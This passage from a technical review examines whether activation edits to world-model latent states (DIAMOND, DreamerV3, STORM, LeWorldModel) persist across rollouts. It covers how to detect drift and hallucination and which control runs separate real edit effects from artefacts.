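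To see whether the benefit faded, Yao and colleagues recomputed the sustained gain over the first one, two, four and eight steps. It fell as the window grew for all three models on Crafter and for DIAMOND and STORM on CoinRun. On Cartpole it never fell much, and for DIAMOND it rose from 6.00 to 9.01 points, plausibly because a small error in the pole's angle grows as the pole falls, so an early correction prevents a bigger error later. In Crafter and CoinRun, new terrain comes into view as the player moves, and correcting a single frame can't supply terrain outside that frame.

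In the STORM run on CoinRun mentioned earlier, the patch raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the patch and 61.3% without it, so the gain had shrunk from about 24 points to about 9. Yao and colleagues picked this run because the repair and the decline were easy to see, and its immediate gain is about four times STORM's CoinRun average. The fading isn't unusual, though, since this run kept 36% of its immediate gain at step 8 and the average for STORM on CoinRun was 43%.

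The gain can shrink without snap-back. If it is zero at step 8, the two runs may have become identical again, or they may still differ but be equally wrong. The score can't separate these cases because it compares each run with reality, not with the other run. Checking whether the edit itself survived also requires measuring the difference between the two runs.

The gains also depend on how good the unedited predictions were. DreamerV3 gained little, but its unedited predictions already scored 94% on a set of CoinRun development levels, so no edit could have added more than about six points there. STORM scored 91% and DIAMOND 82% on the same levels. DIAMOND's large immediate gain on CoinRun came from repairing a poor simulator, since its predictions there were worse on average than repeating the last real frame.

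Even a perfect repair may not help if the model's dynamics are wrong. Vakalis made matched changes in a simulator of a running robot and in three trained copies of LeWorldModel. The models encoded the relevant task variable, and the real effects of the changes could be decoded from their latents. But the models' five-step predictions of these effects were less accurate than predicting no effect. The predicted effects pointed in the wrong direction and were too large. A model like this could keep an edit from fading and still turn it into an error, much as TD-MPC2 did in the pendulum experiment.

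### Why the practical editors fell short

The ten practical editors, which Yao and colleagues call fitted editors, must compute a correction without the reference activation. Four add directions derived from average corrections or from probes. Five learn to predict a correction from the current activation and a description of the desired frame. One of these, LoReFT, learns a few directions and how far to move along each. The tenth moves along paths between activations recorded during training.

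Most edits had little sustained effect. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, six had a sustained gain of more than one point and four had a sustained loss of more than one point. Many of the confidence intervals include zero.

In 68 of the 90 combinations, the editors' sustained gain was lower on the test data than on the validation data, and in 25 it went from a gain to a loss. Some decline was inevitable, because the researchers chose each editor's strength by its validation score, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. For Crafter, they had only 15 events for training and six for validation. Yao and colleagues accept that editors trained on much more data might do better. With similarly little data, an edit that works on a few development games has a fair chance of failing on new ones.

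Liu and Chen's low-rank method kept a velocity edit going for 12 steps in their two-disc model, but it gained at most 1.09 points here. The comparison favors the original setting, where the model had trained on both ordinary and counterfactual trajectories and the method learned from 1,024 examples.

An editor can fail because its correction is too small or because it points in the wrong direction. Yao and colleagues separated these two causes by rescaling the reference correction to match the size of each editor's correction.

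- For LoReFT on DIAMOND's Crafter predictions, the editor gained 0.18 points and the reference direction at the same size gained 0.48, far below the full patch's 10.76. Here the main problem was size. Part of it may come from the study's own rules, which limited most versions of LoReFT to a tenth of the edit size allowed to the simpler editors.
- For LoReFT on STORM's Cartpole predictions, the editor gained 0.59 points and the reference direction at the same size gained 10.02. The edit was easily big enough, but it pointed the wrong way.

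A practical editor won in only one case, and the result is odd. On DreamerV3's Cartpole predictions, LoReFT had a sustained gain of 3.22 points, compared with 0.92 for the reference patch and 0.24 for random edits of the same size. It won under all three random seeds. But the sustained gain was also 3.22 when the researchers requested no change, by setting the desired frame to the one the model was already predicting.

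LoReFT's benefit therefore didn't depend on which edit the researchers requested. It had probably learned a general fix for this model's errors on Cartpole. That is useful for improving predictions, but a positive gain so obtained isn't evidence that the edited state encodes the requested content. Requesting no change is an easy test, and it would be just as informative for an edit that is supposed to move a ball.

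### What carries an edit forward

Yao and colleagues next asked which part of the state carries an edit after the first step. Their method, component restoration, lets an edited run continue for one step and then resets one part of its state to the value from the unedited run. If $G$ is the average gain over steps 9 to 24, the loss from resetting part $c$ is

$$L_c = G_{\text{edited}} - G_{\text{edited, } c \text{ reset}}$$

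A large positive loss suggests the benefit depended on that part. A negative loss means the reset improved the predictions, so the part was involved in some harm. In DreamerV3 and STORM, the two parts are the sampled codes and the memory (for STORM, the cached history). DIAMOND has no separate memory, so the researchers compared the newest frame in its four-frame buffer with the three older ones. As a check, they also reset both parts together, and the run then matched the unedited one exactly.

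The table shows six of the nine results for reference patching, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain over steps 9–24 | After resetting the newest frame or codes | After resetting the older frames or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
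| STORM, Cartpole | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |
| STORM, Crafter | 1.88 | 0.87 | 1.39 |

In DIAMOND, the newest frame carries nearly all of the edit's benefit. By the time of the reset, the edited frame is one of the three older frames in the buffer. Resetting the newest frame removes the benefit even though the edited frame is still there, while resetting the older frames reduces it only a little. The edit seems to last because the model redraws its effect in the next frame.

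In DreamerV3, by contrast, the memory carries most of the lasting effect. Resetting the later codes changes little, while resetting the memory removes most of the gain. The pattern is stronger for LoReFT's edits on Cartpole, where a gain of 4.75 points became 4.74 after the codes were reset and 0.20 after the memory was reset.

In STORM, resetting either the codes or the history removed about half of the gain on Cartpole, so an edit to only one of them would leave out something that helps the edit last.

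*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) raises a similar question about language models. It reports that steering a model briefly at the start of its output can affect the format of its final answer, long after the steering has stopped. The paper leaves open whether the effect persists in an internal state or in the text, since the model reads its own earlier words as it continues. DreamerV3 resembles the first possibility and DIAMOND the second, because DIAMOND passes only its generated frames to the next step.

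An edit can also move within a single memory. In Chen and Liu's two-disc model, the edit left its original directions almost at once but kept working. They found similar behaviour in an LSTM, a different type of recurrent network, where restarting the model from the predicted change kept 89% to 99% of the edit's benefit. A researcher who checks only the numbers that were edited could therefore wrongly conclude that the edit has vanished.

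Component restoration has the same weakness as swapping coordinates. Resetting one part creates a hybrid of the edited and unedited runs, and its parts may not fit together. The damage could come from this mismatch instead of the loss of the edit. In DIAMOND's Cartpole result, for example, resetting the newest frame took the gain from 12.88 points to −1.20, which is worse than never editing. Losing the edit can explain a fall to zero, but not the further loss of 1.20 points.

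Yao and colleagues raise this problem and partly control for it. They made random edits of the same size, applied the same resets, and subtracted the resulting loss from the loss for the real edit. A mismatch that hurts all hybrid states equally should cancel out. They ran this control for two types of edit, reference patching and a version of LoReFT trained on later frames, in three of the nine combinations. Five of the 12 resulting comparisons had confidence intervals that excluded zero.

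The clearest results support the main account. Resetting DreamerV3's memory caused an extra loss of 0.96 points for reference patching on Cartpole and 4.62 points for the LoReFT edit. In STORM, the extra loss for reference patching on Cartpole was 3.55 points for the codes and 2.84 for the history. None of the comparisons for STORM on Crafter excluded zero, and DIAMOND had no random controls. The contrast between DIAMOND's newest and older frames is still large enough to be fairly convincing, but the mismatch could have affected its exact size.

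Random edits are also an imperfect control for real ones. A real edit may change the codes and the memory in a coordinated way, so separating those changes could do more damage than separating two random ones. That extra damage would then look like evidence that the part carries the edit.

### Natural activations that made predictions worse

Two of the experiments test whether writing in natural values is enough to make an edit last. In the first, Yao and colleagues repeated reference patching for DreamerV3 on Crafter, but took the reference from a real image eight steps earlier.

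| Reference | Immediate gain | Sustained gain | Gain at step 8 | Average size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 73.64 |
| Eight steps old | −0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 73.47 |

The outdated reference is an ordinary output of the encoder, and the two edits were almost the same size on average. Yet using the outdated reference changed the immediate effect from a gain of 2.71 points to a loss of 0.48. Yao and colleagues give no confidence interval for the loss, so it might be close to zero, but the immediate benefit was clearly gone.

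A density check on the new value alone would give no reason to reject the outdated reference. The value fails two other requirements from earlier in this report, because it doesn't fit the recent history and it describes the wrong moment. A conditional check, such as the probability of the sampled codes given the memory, would have been more likely to catch it.

The small sustained gain is harder to explain. Perhaps some of the terrain from eight steps earlier was still in view, so the old image corrected a few lasting errors while putting moving objects in the wrong place. If so, an edit can misrepresent the current state and still slightly improve later predictions, which is a reason to report both gains.

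The second experiment uses the editor that moves only along paths between observed activations. It adapts a method from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), which found that following the curve of natural activations gave more natural outputs than moving in a straight line. In Yao and colleagues' version, each training activation is a point in a network, linked to its nearest neighbours. The editor picks a point whose frame resembles the desired one and isn't too far from the current activation. It then finds the shortest route to that point through the network and moves the activation some or all of the way along it.

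On DIAMOND's Cartpole predictions, this editor had a sustained gain of −2.94 points, the worst result of any practical editor in any combination, although one might expect it to be the safest of the ten. The confidence interval, from −4.67 to −1.20, is entirely below zero. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect, so the harm came from the direction of the edits rather than their size. In validation, the same editor had gained 3.83 points.

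This is weaker evidence against natural paths than it sounds. The Cartpole training set had only 36 events, and each DIAMOND activation contains 262,144 numbers. With so few points, a straight link between two neighbours may cross a region where no natural activation lies. Yao and colleagues warn that some paths may consist of a single straight segment. The editor also helped in some cases, gaining 0.60 points for DreamerV3 on Cartpole and 0.24 for STORM on Crafter.

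A much denser network would still leave a second problem, because every point in it comes from another episode with its own cart position, pole angle and speed. An editor that reached one of these points exactly would insert a natural activation for the wrong situation, as in the outdated-reference test.

There is also a hint that an edit can become more useful by going past the natural value. In STORM on Cartpole, the full reference patch gained 8.90 points. Enlarging the same correction by about 43% on average, to match the size of an edit from the later-trained version of LoReFT, raised the gain to 10.02. The edit changes the scores from which STORM draws its codes, so a larger edit may make the model more likely to draw the codes that fit the real frame. The codes are still legal because the model samples them in the usual way.

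Yao and colleagues report the size of each edit, but not how far the edited state lies from natural states or how probable it is given the memory. Their results therefore don't test whether leaving the natural distribution causes edits to fail. An editor with a poor score may have produced a malformed state or a normal state with the wrong content, and the published gains don't show which. Applying the earlier distance measures to the same runs would show whether the edits that faded or did harm were also the ones that produced unusual states.

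The scores also come only from predicted frames. The study didn't test whether an agent would choose a different action after an edit, or whether the edit worked through a hidden pathway. DreamerV3's actor takes the codes and the memory directly as input, so an edit could change the agent's behaviour without changing any frame's score.

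## Tracking an edited rollout for drift and hallucination

At every step of the rollout, a researcher has to record both how unusual the state is and the value of the variable that the edit was supposed to change. Both measurements are needed because an edit can persist while leaving the model in an unusual state, and the state can also be ordinary after the edit has disappeared.

### Recording the curves

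1. Copy the model's complete state just before the edit, including its memory or cached history.
2. Edit one copy and leave the other alone.
3. Run both copies forward with the same actions and the same random draws.
4. At every step $k$, compute a score $s_k$ for how unusual the state is, and the target variable $y_k$, in both runs.
5. If a simulator is available, make the same change there and record the true effect on $y_k$.

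The curves to plot are the differences between the two runs:

$$\Delta s_k = s_k^{\text{edited}} - s_k^{\text{unedited}}, \qquad \Delta y_k = y_k^{\text{edited}} - y_k^{\text{unedited}}$$

The score can be one of the distance or density measures described earlier, or one of the uncertainty signals below.

The unedited run is necessary because unedited rollouts drift too. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) measured the distance between a rollout's latent and the encoder's latent for the true state at the same moment. Under both training methods it compared, this distance grew, then levelled off near the size of the system's ordinary long-run variation. Once the edited and unedited runs are both about as wrong as they can get, $\Delta s_k$ will be close to zero whatever the edit did, so the comparison is useful only while the unedited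 run is still reasonably accurate.

Sharing the random draws matters just as much. Suppose each of 32 codes takes its usual option 90% of the time and a single alternative otherwise. Two unedited runs with separate draws would disagree on at least one code in 99.8% of steps, which could easily hide the effect of a small edit. Ma and colleagues define paired rollouts to cover changes to the state as well as to the actions, and they use the same random number in both runs at each time step. In their small grid-world example, the parts of the picture that the change couldn't have affected were almost identical in the two runs when the draws were shared, but had random differences all over them when the draws were separate.

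They also propose a measure of side effects. The researcher makes the change in the simulator and marks the region $D_k$ of each frame where it really has an effect. Any difference between the model's two runs outside that region is an error:

$$L = \sum_k d\big(x_k^{\text{edited}} \odot (1 - D_k),\; x_k^{\text{unedited}} \odot (1 - D_k)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the predicted frame, $d$ is a distance between images, and multiplying by $1 - D_k$ blanks out the affected region. In Breakout, $L$ would detect a brick that disappears on the far side of the screen from the ball. $L$ doesn't work if the edit moves the camera, because the affected region then covers the whole frame.

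### Four outcomes

Most edits start with a worse score than the unedited run. What happens next gives four combinations.

| | Intended effect persists | Intended effect vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Score returns to the unedited level | Successful edit, if the simulator agrees | Snap-back |
| Score stays worse | Likely hallucination | Failed edit that left damage behind |

If the edit that moves the Breakout ball to the left succeeds, the ball carries on from its new position and the state soon looks like any other state with a ball on the left. In snap-back, the state also looks normal, but the ball has returned to the right. The score alone can't distinguish these outcomes. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the score recovered after one step even though the edit eventually lost half of the requested change.

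If the ball stays on the left but the score stays bad, the model is extrapolating from a state unlike those in its training data. Its predictions may still be right, but the ball could just as well pass through the bricks. In the last case, the ball is back on the right but something else is still wrong, such as the memory of which bricks are missing, and that can also cause hallucinations later.

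"Persists" means that $\Delta y_k$ follows the effect of the same change in the simulator, so an effect that also fades in the simulator isn't snap-back. If the edited state's score was normal from the start, the score can't show a recovery, so only the target curve is informative.

### Confident and wrong

A score can recover while the predictions get worse, so the top row of the table is less safe than it looks. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found this in Dreamer-type models on four simulated control tasks. They trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty score. They started 50-step rollouts from the states with the lowest and highest disagreement, and compared the predicted body positions with those from a simulator that executed the same actions.

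Uncertainty in the rollouts from unfamiliar states started high but quickly fell to the same level as in the rollouts from familiar states, while the errors in body position kept growing. The models also systematically overestimated the reward. Berger and colleagues attribute this to attractors in the dynamics, which draw the rollout towards regions that the training data covers well. Their direct evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and they describe it as observational.

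Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the fall in uncertainty. The researchers picked starting states with high disagreement, so some decline was likely anyway. The agent's policy also chose the actions during the rollout, so it may have steered the model back to familiar behaviour. Neither point explains the growing errors. But the starting states weren't produced by edits, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen, not how often edits cause it.

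Disagreement can stay low even after the dynamics have undone the edit, because it measures only whether the networks' predictions agree on the next step from the current state, not whether the rollout should be in that state. If the dynamics have moved the ball back to the right, every later prediction about a ball on the right may be easy, and all five networks' predictions will agree.

One remedy is to look at the whole path. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

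$$\log p(\text{rollout}) = \sum_k \log p(z_{k+1} \mid z_k, a_k)$$

Suppose an ordinary step adds −2 to the running total and the jump back to the right adds −30. One step later the current score is −2 again, but the total stays 28 below that of the unedited run. A gradual return over 20 steps, each 1.4 worse than usual, would leave the same deficit even if no single step looked abnormal. The running total is therefore worth plotting alongside the current score.

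A score for the whole latent can also miss an error in the one variable that matters. The LeWorldModel copies that Vakalis tested on a running robot predicted the wrong effects on its speed, even though the overall change in their latents had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real change. In a two-dimensional latent, for example, a real change of $(10, 1)$ and a predicted change of $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the second coordinate moves the wrong way. If that coordinate is the target, only the $\Delta y_k$ curve will show the error.

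### Warning signs inside the model

Hansen and Wang looked for signals that a world model already produces, whereas Berger and colleagues needed an extra ensemble. Hansen and Wang's dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from the 200 training tasks and ten new tasks mentioned earlier, with actions, rewards and a working simulator for each task.

Besides the perceptual hallucinations described earlier, they distinguish two failures of the dynamics. In action-marginalised hallucination, the model predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on the action. They detect it by shuffling the actions between examples and checking whether the prediction error rises by less than 10%. An edited rollout from such a model could show the ball in its new place but a paddle that doesn't respond to the joystick. In scene-diverging hallucination, the rollout contains physically implausible events,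 such as a Pong ball teleporting back into play after a point. To measure this, they count a rollout as divergent if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

Two of their signals come from the way the model generates each latent, which starts as noise and becomes cleaner over several substeps. At every substep, the model estimates the final result. Flow instability, $u_f$, is how much this estimate changes between the later substeps. Inter-seed variance, $u_s$, is how much the final results differ when the model starts from different noise with the same history and action. In a paired rollout, both copies should use the same set of extra noise samples. Inter-seed variance can't separate gaps in what the model has learned from real randomness, since even a perfect model should give varied predictions for a ball that might emerge from behind the bricks in several places.

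Hansen and Wang correct both signals for motion in the same way as the round-trip residual, dividing them by $m$, the typical change in the latent between steps. For edits, $m$ should be the average for the task, not a running estimate from the edited rollout. If an edit freezes the ball, a running $m$ will fall and the score will rise, even if the model's uncertainty has not increased.

The table shows how well each signal identified the tasks with each failure, as AUROC.

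| Signal | Actions ignored | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Flow instability, corrected for motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Flow instability, uncorrected | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Inter-seed variance, corrected for motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each corrected signal, including the round-trip residual, had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout error. That correlation is strong, but part of it may reflect which tasks are hard, since the sequences came from 200 very different tasks. Someone editing a latent state needs to make a much finer distinction, between two rollouts of the same game from the same moment. For diverging scenes, the corrected signals also did barely better than motion alone.

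### Is hallucination a gap in the data?

Hansen and Wang argue that models hallucinate mainly where they have seen too few examples. In maps for four tasks, the round-trip residual was highest around the edges of the region the training data covered. The training data was also very uneven, with 26% of frames coming from just 20 tasks. When they continued training with every task sampled equally often, rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels, the model became more sensitive to actions, and all three signals fell.

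They then used the round-trip residual to choose what data to collect, favouring action sequences whose predictions had high residuals. On the ten new tasks, the original model's rollouts were 12.4 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. After further training that included 50 of these targeted recordings per task, they were 3.0 decibels better. With recordings of people playing, they were 3.9 decibels better, and with recordings of random actions, 2.7. However, planning with the model trained on random actions scored 0.228, compared with 0.276 before the extra training. This drop may be noise, since there were only three test episodes per task, but it fits the idea that the data has to cover the situations that matter for the task.

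What would count against the thesis? It would be in trouble if models hallucinated just as often where they had plenty of data, or if a new training method removed hallucinations without any new data. There is already some evidence of this kind:

- The number of training frames for a task was almost useless for predicting diverging scenes, with an AUROC of 0.534. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, though, because a thousand nearly identical frames cover very little.
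- In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, a change in the training method kept rollout error below a fixed threshold for 6.97 time units instead of 3.87.
- Vakalis trained LeWorldModel three times on a task that involves spinning an object, with different random seeds. One copy predicted the effects of actions worse than a guess of no effect ($R^2 = -0.87$), while the other two had some success (0.29 and 0.37). If all three used the same recordings, coverage can't explain the difference.

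This suggests that coverage isn't the only cause, though it could still be the main one. Hansen and Wang also note that they haven't tested larger models or real robots. Adding recordings has a more basic limit as a remedy for edits, because recordings can fill in rare ball positions but can't cover a latent state that no game ever produces.

### Would a correction remove the edit?

A score that detects bad states may also be able to repair them. Alrasheed and colleagues' method MEND, introduced earlier as a distance measure, does both. Under MEND's definition, a predicted latent is hallucinated if it lies outside $R(z_t, a_t)$, the set of states that the real environment could reach from $z_t$ in one step under the action taken, $a_t$. Such a latent may still lie in $R(z_t)$, the set reachable in one step under some action, in which case a different action could have led to it. Otherwise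 no action could have, as when a wall dissolves.

MEND trains a network on about 500 real trajectories by adding Gaussian noise to a true next latent and training the network to predict the direction back to the original. Given a predicted latent $\hat{z}_{t+1}$, the network outputs a vector $s_\theta(\hat{z}_{t+1} \mid z_t)$ that points towards the states reachable from $z_t$. The length of the vector is the hallucination score, and moving the predicted latent along the vector corrects it. The latent in these experiments consists of 196 tokens, one per image patch, so the length of each token's part of the vector shows where in the image the error is.

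The average precision for locating bad tokens was 0.712 in the first navigation task and 0.874 in the second, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. It stayed about as high deep into a rollout, when the worst fifth of the tokens contained more than 80% of the error. The corrections improved nearly every prediction, but they reduced the error of a single prediction by only 6.4% and 3.0%.

Would such a correction erase the edit under study? If it is applied at the moment of the edit, it could. The real ball can't cross the screen in one frame, so a latent with the ball suddenly on the left is a hallucination by MEND's definition, and the correction would push it back. The method does include an anchor term that pulls the result towards the uncorrected latent $\hat{z}$:

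$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\big(d - \rho\,(z - \hat{z})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the estimated displacement to the nearest valid state, $\eta = 0.3$ is the step size and $\rho = 0.1$ is the strength of the anchor. The anchor is too weak to protect an edit. If $d$ were exactly right, MEND's ten steps would leave only about 11% of the distance between the edited latent and the nearest valid state. The corrections are modest in practice, which suggests that less of the edit would actually be lost.

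An edit that moves the ball to a position it could have reached under another action is safer. The edited state is a valid successor of $z_t$, so the correction can't remove it. Alrasheed and colleagues point out that this also limits MEND's ability to correct errors, because the network can't distinguish a wrong but reachable prediction from a correct one. Adding information about the action didn't improve detection.

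A sensible compromise is to leave the edited step alone and start correcting one step later, in both runs. The network then measures what is reachable from the edited state, so a ball that continues from its new position is fine. A ball that jumps back to the right should get a bad score, so MEND could detect sudden snap-back. This assumes the network works when $z_t$ itself is an edited state, which nobody has tested.

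Alrasheed and colleagues also found that when they corrected only the first step of a rollout, the improvement disappeared immediately. A correction is itself an edit to a latent state, so this is another edit that didn't last. Correcting every step worked better, but the reduction in error still shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth. Both tasks were simple and deterministic, and the paper didn't test whether the corrections improved an agent's actions.

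### Uncertainty far from the training data

Edited states are often far from the training data, where uncertainty scores may be least reliable. Vakalis tested how well disagreement between predictors tracks their error, using five predictors trained separately on top of the same image encoder. When the robot followed its trained policy, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. When it acted randomly, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. Less familiar starting situations and less familiar actions each weakened the correlation.

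One possible fix is to add a score for how far the state is from the training data. When Vakalis gave this score and disagreement equal weight, the ranking of errors improved slightly for the original five predictors but got worse for two other types of model.

| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement plus support score | 0.756 | 0.388 |
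| Support score alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The losses of 0.020 and 0.028 (before rounding) are small, but both confidence intervals exclude zero. Both tests used the same task and formula, so a different correction might still work. The results do show that a researcher should check a combined score from one model against real errors before trusting it on another.

Another option is to train a confidence score directly on the model's mistakes. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin et al., 2025) attaches a small network to a video model for robots. The network reads the video model's internal features and estimates the probability that the error in each small part of the predicted latent is below a chosen threshold. Unlike MEND, it needs the true outcomes for training. The paper tests it on unfamiliar scenes with a real robot, but an edited latent is a different kind of unfamiliar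 input. With a simulator, one could make the same changes in simulation, record the true outcomes, and include edited rollouts in the training set.

### Surprise needs an observation

Dreamer seems to offer a simpler measure, because its training already compares the prior with the posterior. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use the difference between them as a measure of surprise:

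$$\text{surprise}_t = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

They found that surprise rises as they add more noise to an agent's sensors, and use surprise to decide which sensors to ignore. The formula requires the observation $x_t$, which a rollout doesn't have, so there is no posterior to compare with the prior.

Decoding the predicted state and encoding the picture again would supply an $x_t$, but this would compare the prediction with a picture made from that same prediction. After snap-back, both would show the ball on the right, so surprise would be low.

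A simulator can provide a proper comparison if it is run both with and without the change. At a chosen step, the researcher makes two copies of the edited model and gives each the frame from one of the runs. Using copies keeps the frames from overwriting the edit in the main rollout. Suppose the edited model's prior puts 90% on the ball being on the left. A frame with the ball on the left raises this to 99%, for a surprise of 0.07 nats, while a frame with the ball on the right lowers it to 1%, for a surprise of 2.22 nats. If the edit still affects the predictions, the frame from the changed run should be much less surprising than the frame from the original run. After snap-back, the order should reverse. If both frames are very surprising, the model is probably predicting something that happens in neither simulator run.

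## Control runs that separate a real effect from an artefact

An edited rollout can follow the intended path for the wrong reason. The test may be so lenient that an unedited run would also pass, or any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect. Researchers use control runs to rule out these explanations. Liu and Chen's study of two colliding discs includes an unusually full set of controls, and one of its experiments would have been badly misleading without them.

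### Six runs, in order

The order matters, because a later run is hard to interpret if an earlier one has gone wrong.

1. No edit. The researcher leaves the state alone and scores the rollout with the same test as an edited one. If it passes, the test is too lenient. It is also worth sending a request for zero change through the editor. This catches an editor that does the same thing whatever the request, as Yao and colleagues found with LoReFT on Cartpole.
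2. The native counterfactual state. The researcher starts a rollout from this state. If the rollout is wrong, the model can't predict the requested future, and a failed edit says little about the editing method.
3. The full hidden difference. The researcher subtracts the original state from the native counterfactual state, then adds the whole difference back at the place where the real edit will go. Since $z + (z^{\text{native}} - z) = z^{\text{native}}$, the rollout has to match the previous one. A mismatch means there is a bug, such as an edit that arrives one step late or misses part of the memory.
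4. A matched random edit. If a random change of the same size works as well, the effect came from disturbing the model and not from the content of the edit.
5. The wrong object. The researcher makes the same kind of edit to the other disc and scores it against the original request. This catches an edit that changes motion in general instead of the motion of one disc.
6. The wrong time. The researcher makes the edit at a different step. If the result still passes, the test can't detect when the change happened.

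### A velocity edit in four directions

Liu and Chen's latent state has 192 numbers, 64 for each of the two discs and 64 for the whole scene. At step 7, they change one component of one disc's velocity by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in either direction. The model then runs alone for 12 steps.

To find the directions for the edit, they take 1,024 examples and compute the full hidden difference for each one. These differences form the rows of a matrix $D$, which they factor by singular value decomposition:

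$$D = L\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the latent space, ordered by how much of the differences' total squared length they account for. The first $r$ columns form the matrix $U_r$, and $r$ is the rank of the edit. Liu and Chen don't subtract the average difference first, so the subspace can also include a shift that all the edits share.

The editor then has to work out how far to move along each direction, which Liu and Chen call addressing the subspace. They fit a linear formula by ridge regression:

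$$c = W^{\top}\tilde{x} + b, \qquad z^{*} = z + U_r c$$

The vector $\tilde{x}$ contains 12 standardized numbers. Eight are the positions and velocities of both discs, and four are the requested changes to the velocity components, three of which are zero. During fitting, the targets for $c$ come from projecting the true hidden differences onto the subspace. During testing, the editor still needs the true positions and velocities, which someone working from video would have to estimate.

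A request for zero change is a useful control because the editor may still produce a nonzero edit. Setting the four requested changes to zero in the formula leaves $b$ and the terms for the discs' current state.

A run passes if it stays within five error limits, which cover the edited velocity, quantities calculated from the state (such as the distance between the discs), the path over the next 12 steps, the variables that should not have changed, and consistency with the simulator's physics. At least 80% of runs must pass, and the median run must be within every limit. Liu and Chen require a model to meet this rule separately in two groups of runs, one with no contact in the 12 steps and one where the discs would have collided without the edit.

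Liu and Chen ran the preliminary controls on three models they had not used to develop the method. They scored the unedited and native counterfactual rollouts against their respective true futures, and at least 92% of runs passed in every test. Injecting the full hidden difference reproduced the native rollout in all 1,536 cases.

Liu and Chen chose the rank on three development models, testing ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32. Ranks 1 and 2 failed, and rank 4 was the smallest to pass in at least two of the three models. The minimum was the same when they supplied the ideal coefficients instead of the formula's estimates, so the lower ranks failed because they had too few directions. Rank 4 may be the minimum because there are four velocity components to edit. If the model encoded each one along its own fixed direction, four directions would be enough and two would not. This is a guess,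 because Liu and Chen didn't test rank 3 and don't interpret the individual directions.

They then froze the procedure and applied it to the fresh models, fitting a new subspace for each.

| Fresh model | Runs that passed, no contact | Runs that passed, contact | Passed both strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Yes |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | Yes |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | No |

Two of three models passed, meeting the target Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random edits of the same size passed in none of the three, and the controls for no edit, the wrong object and the wrong time also gave the expected results. The third model failed only in the stratum without collisions, which sounds easier but has a limit on path error about half as large.

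The wrong-time control and Liu and Chen's reuse test probably give different results because they are scored differently. In the reuse test, Liu and Chen applied the subspace and formula fitted at step 7 unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, and two of the three models passed at every step. The correct answer in that test is a path whose velocity changes at the new step. In the wrong-time control, the correct answer is still the path that changes at the original step, so even a good edit should miss it.

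The editor also worked when Liu and Chen used it to change both velocity components of one disc at once, although they had fitted it only on single changes. In the median model, 90.1% of these double edits passed, compared with 97.0% for the native counterfactual state. For the double edits, they added a control that changes the velocity of the correct disc by the correct amount but in the wrong direction, usually by swapping the two requested components. This control did not reproduce the intended effect. It is a harder control than a random edit because it is a sensible edit for a different request.

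### Random edits are easy to beat

In a latent space with many dimensions, a random edit is almost always nearly perpendicular to the real one. The typical cosine between them is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.07 for a latent state with $d = 192$ numbers. The random edit is therefore an almost unrelated change, and most of it may lie in directions that natural states hardly use.

It may also be weaker than the real edit, even at the same length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain this for language models. For a small edit of length $c$ along a unit direction $v$, the change in the model's output distribution is roughly

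$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^{\top} F v$$

where $F$ is a matrix that measures how sensitive the output is to each direction. Two edits with the same $c$ can have very different effects if $v^{\top}Fv$ differs. Luo and colleagues therefore adjust the length of each control until it disturbs the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real edit does.

One experiment compared a direction for making Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with three kinds of control direction, 320 of each. The real direction changed the behaviour score by 4.23.

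| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real edit | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of the activations | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt from the same examples with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

By the strict standard that Luo and colleagues had set, the real edit's average effect was clearly larger than those of the first two kinds of control but not the third. The third kind has a flaw, though, because all four of its directions that beat the real edit had cosines of at least 0.80 with it, so they were partly the same edit. The second kind seems a good compromise for world models because it disturbs the state in ways that natural states vary.

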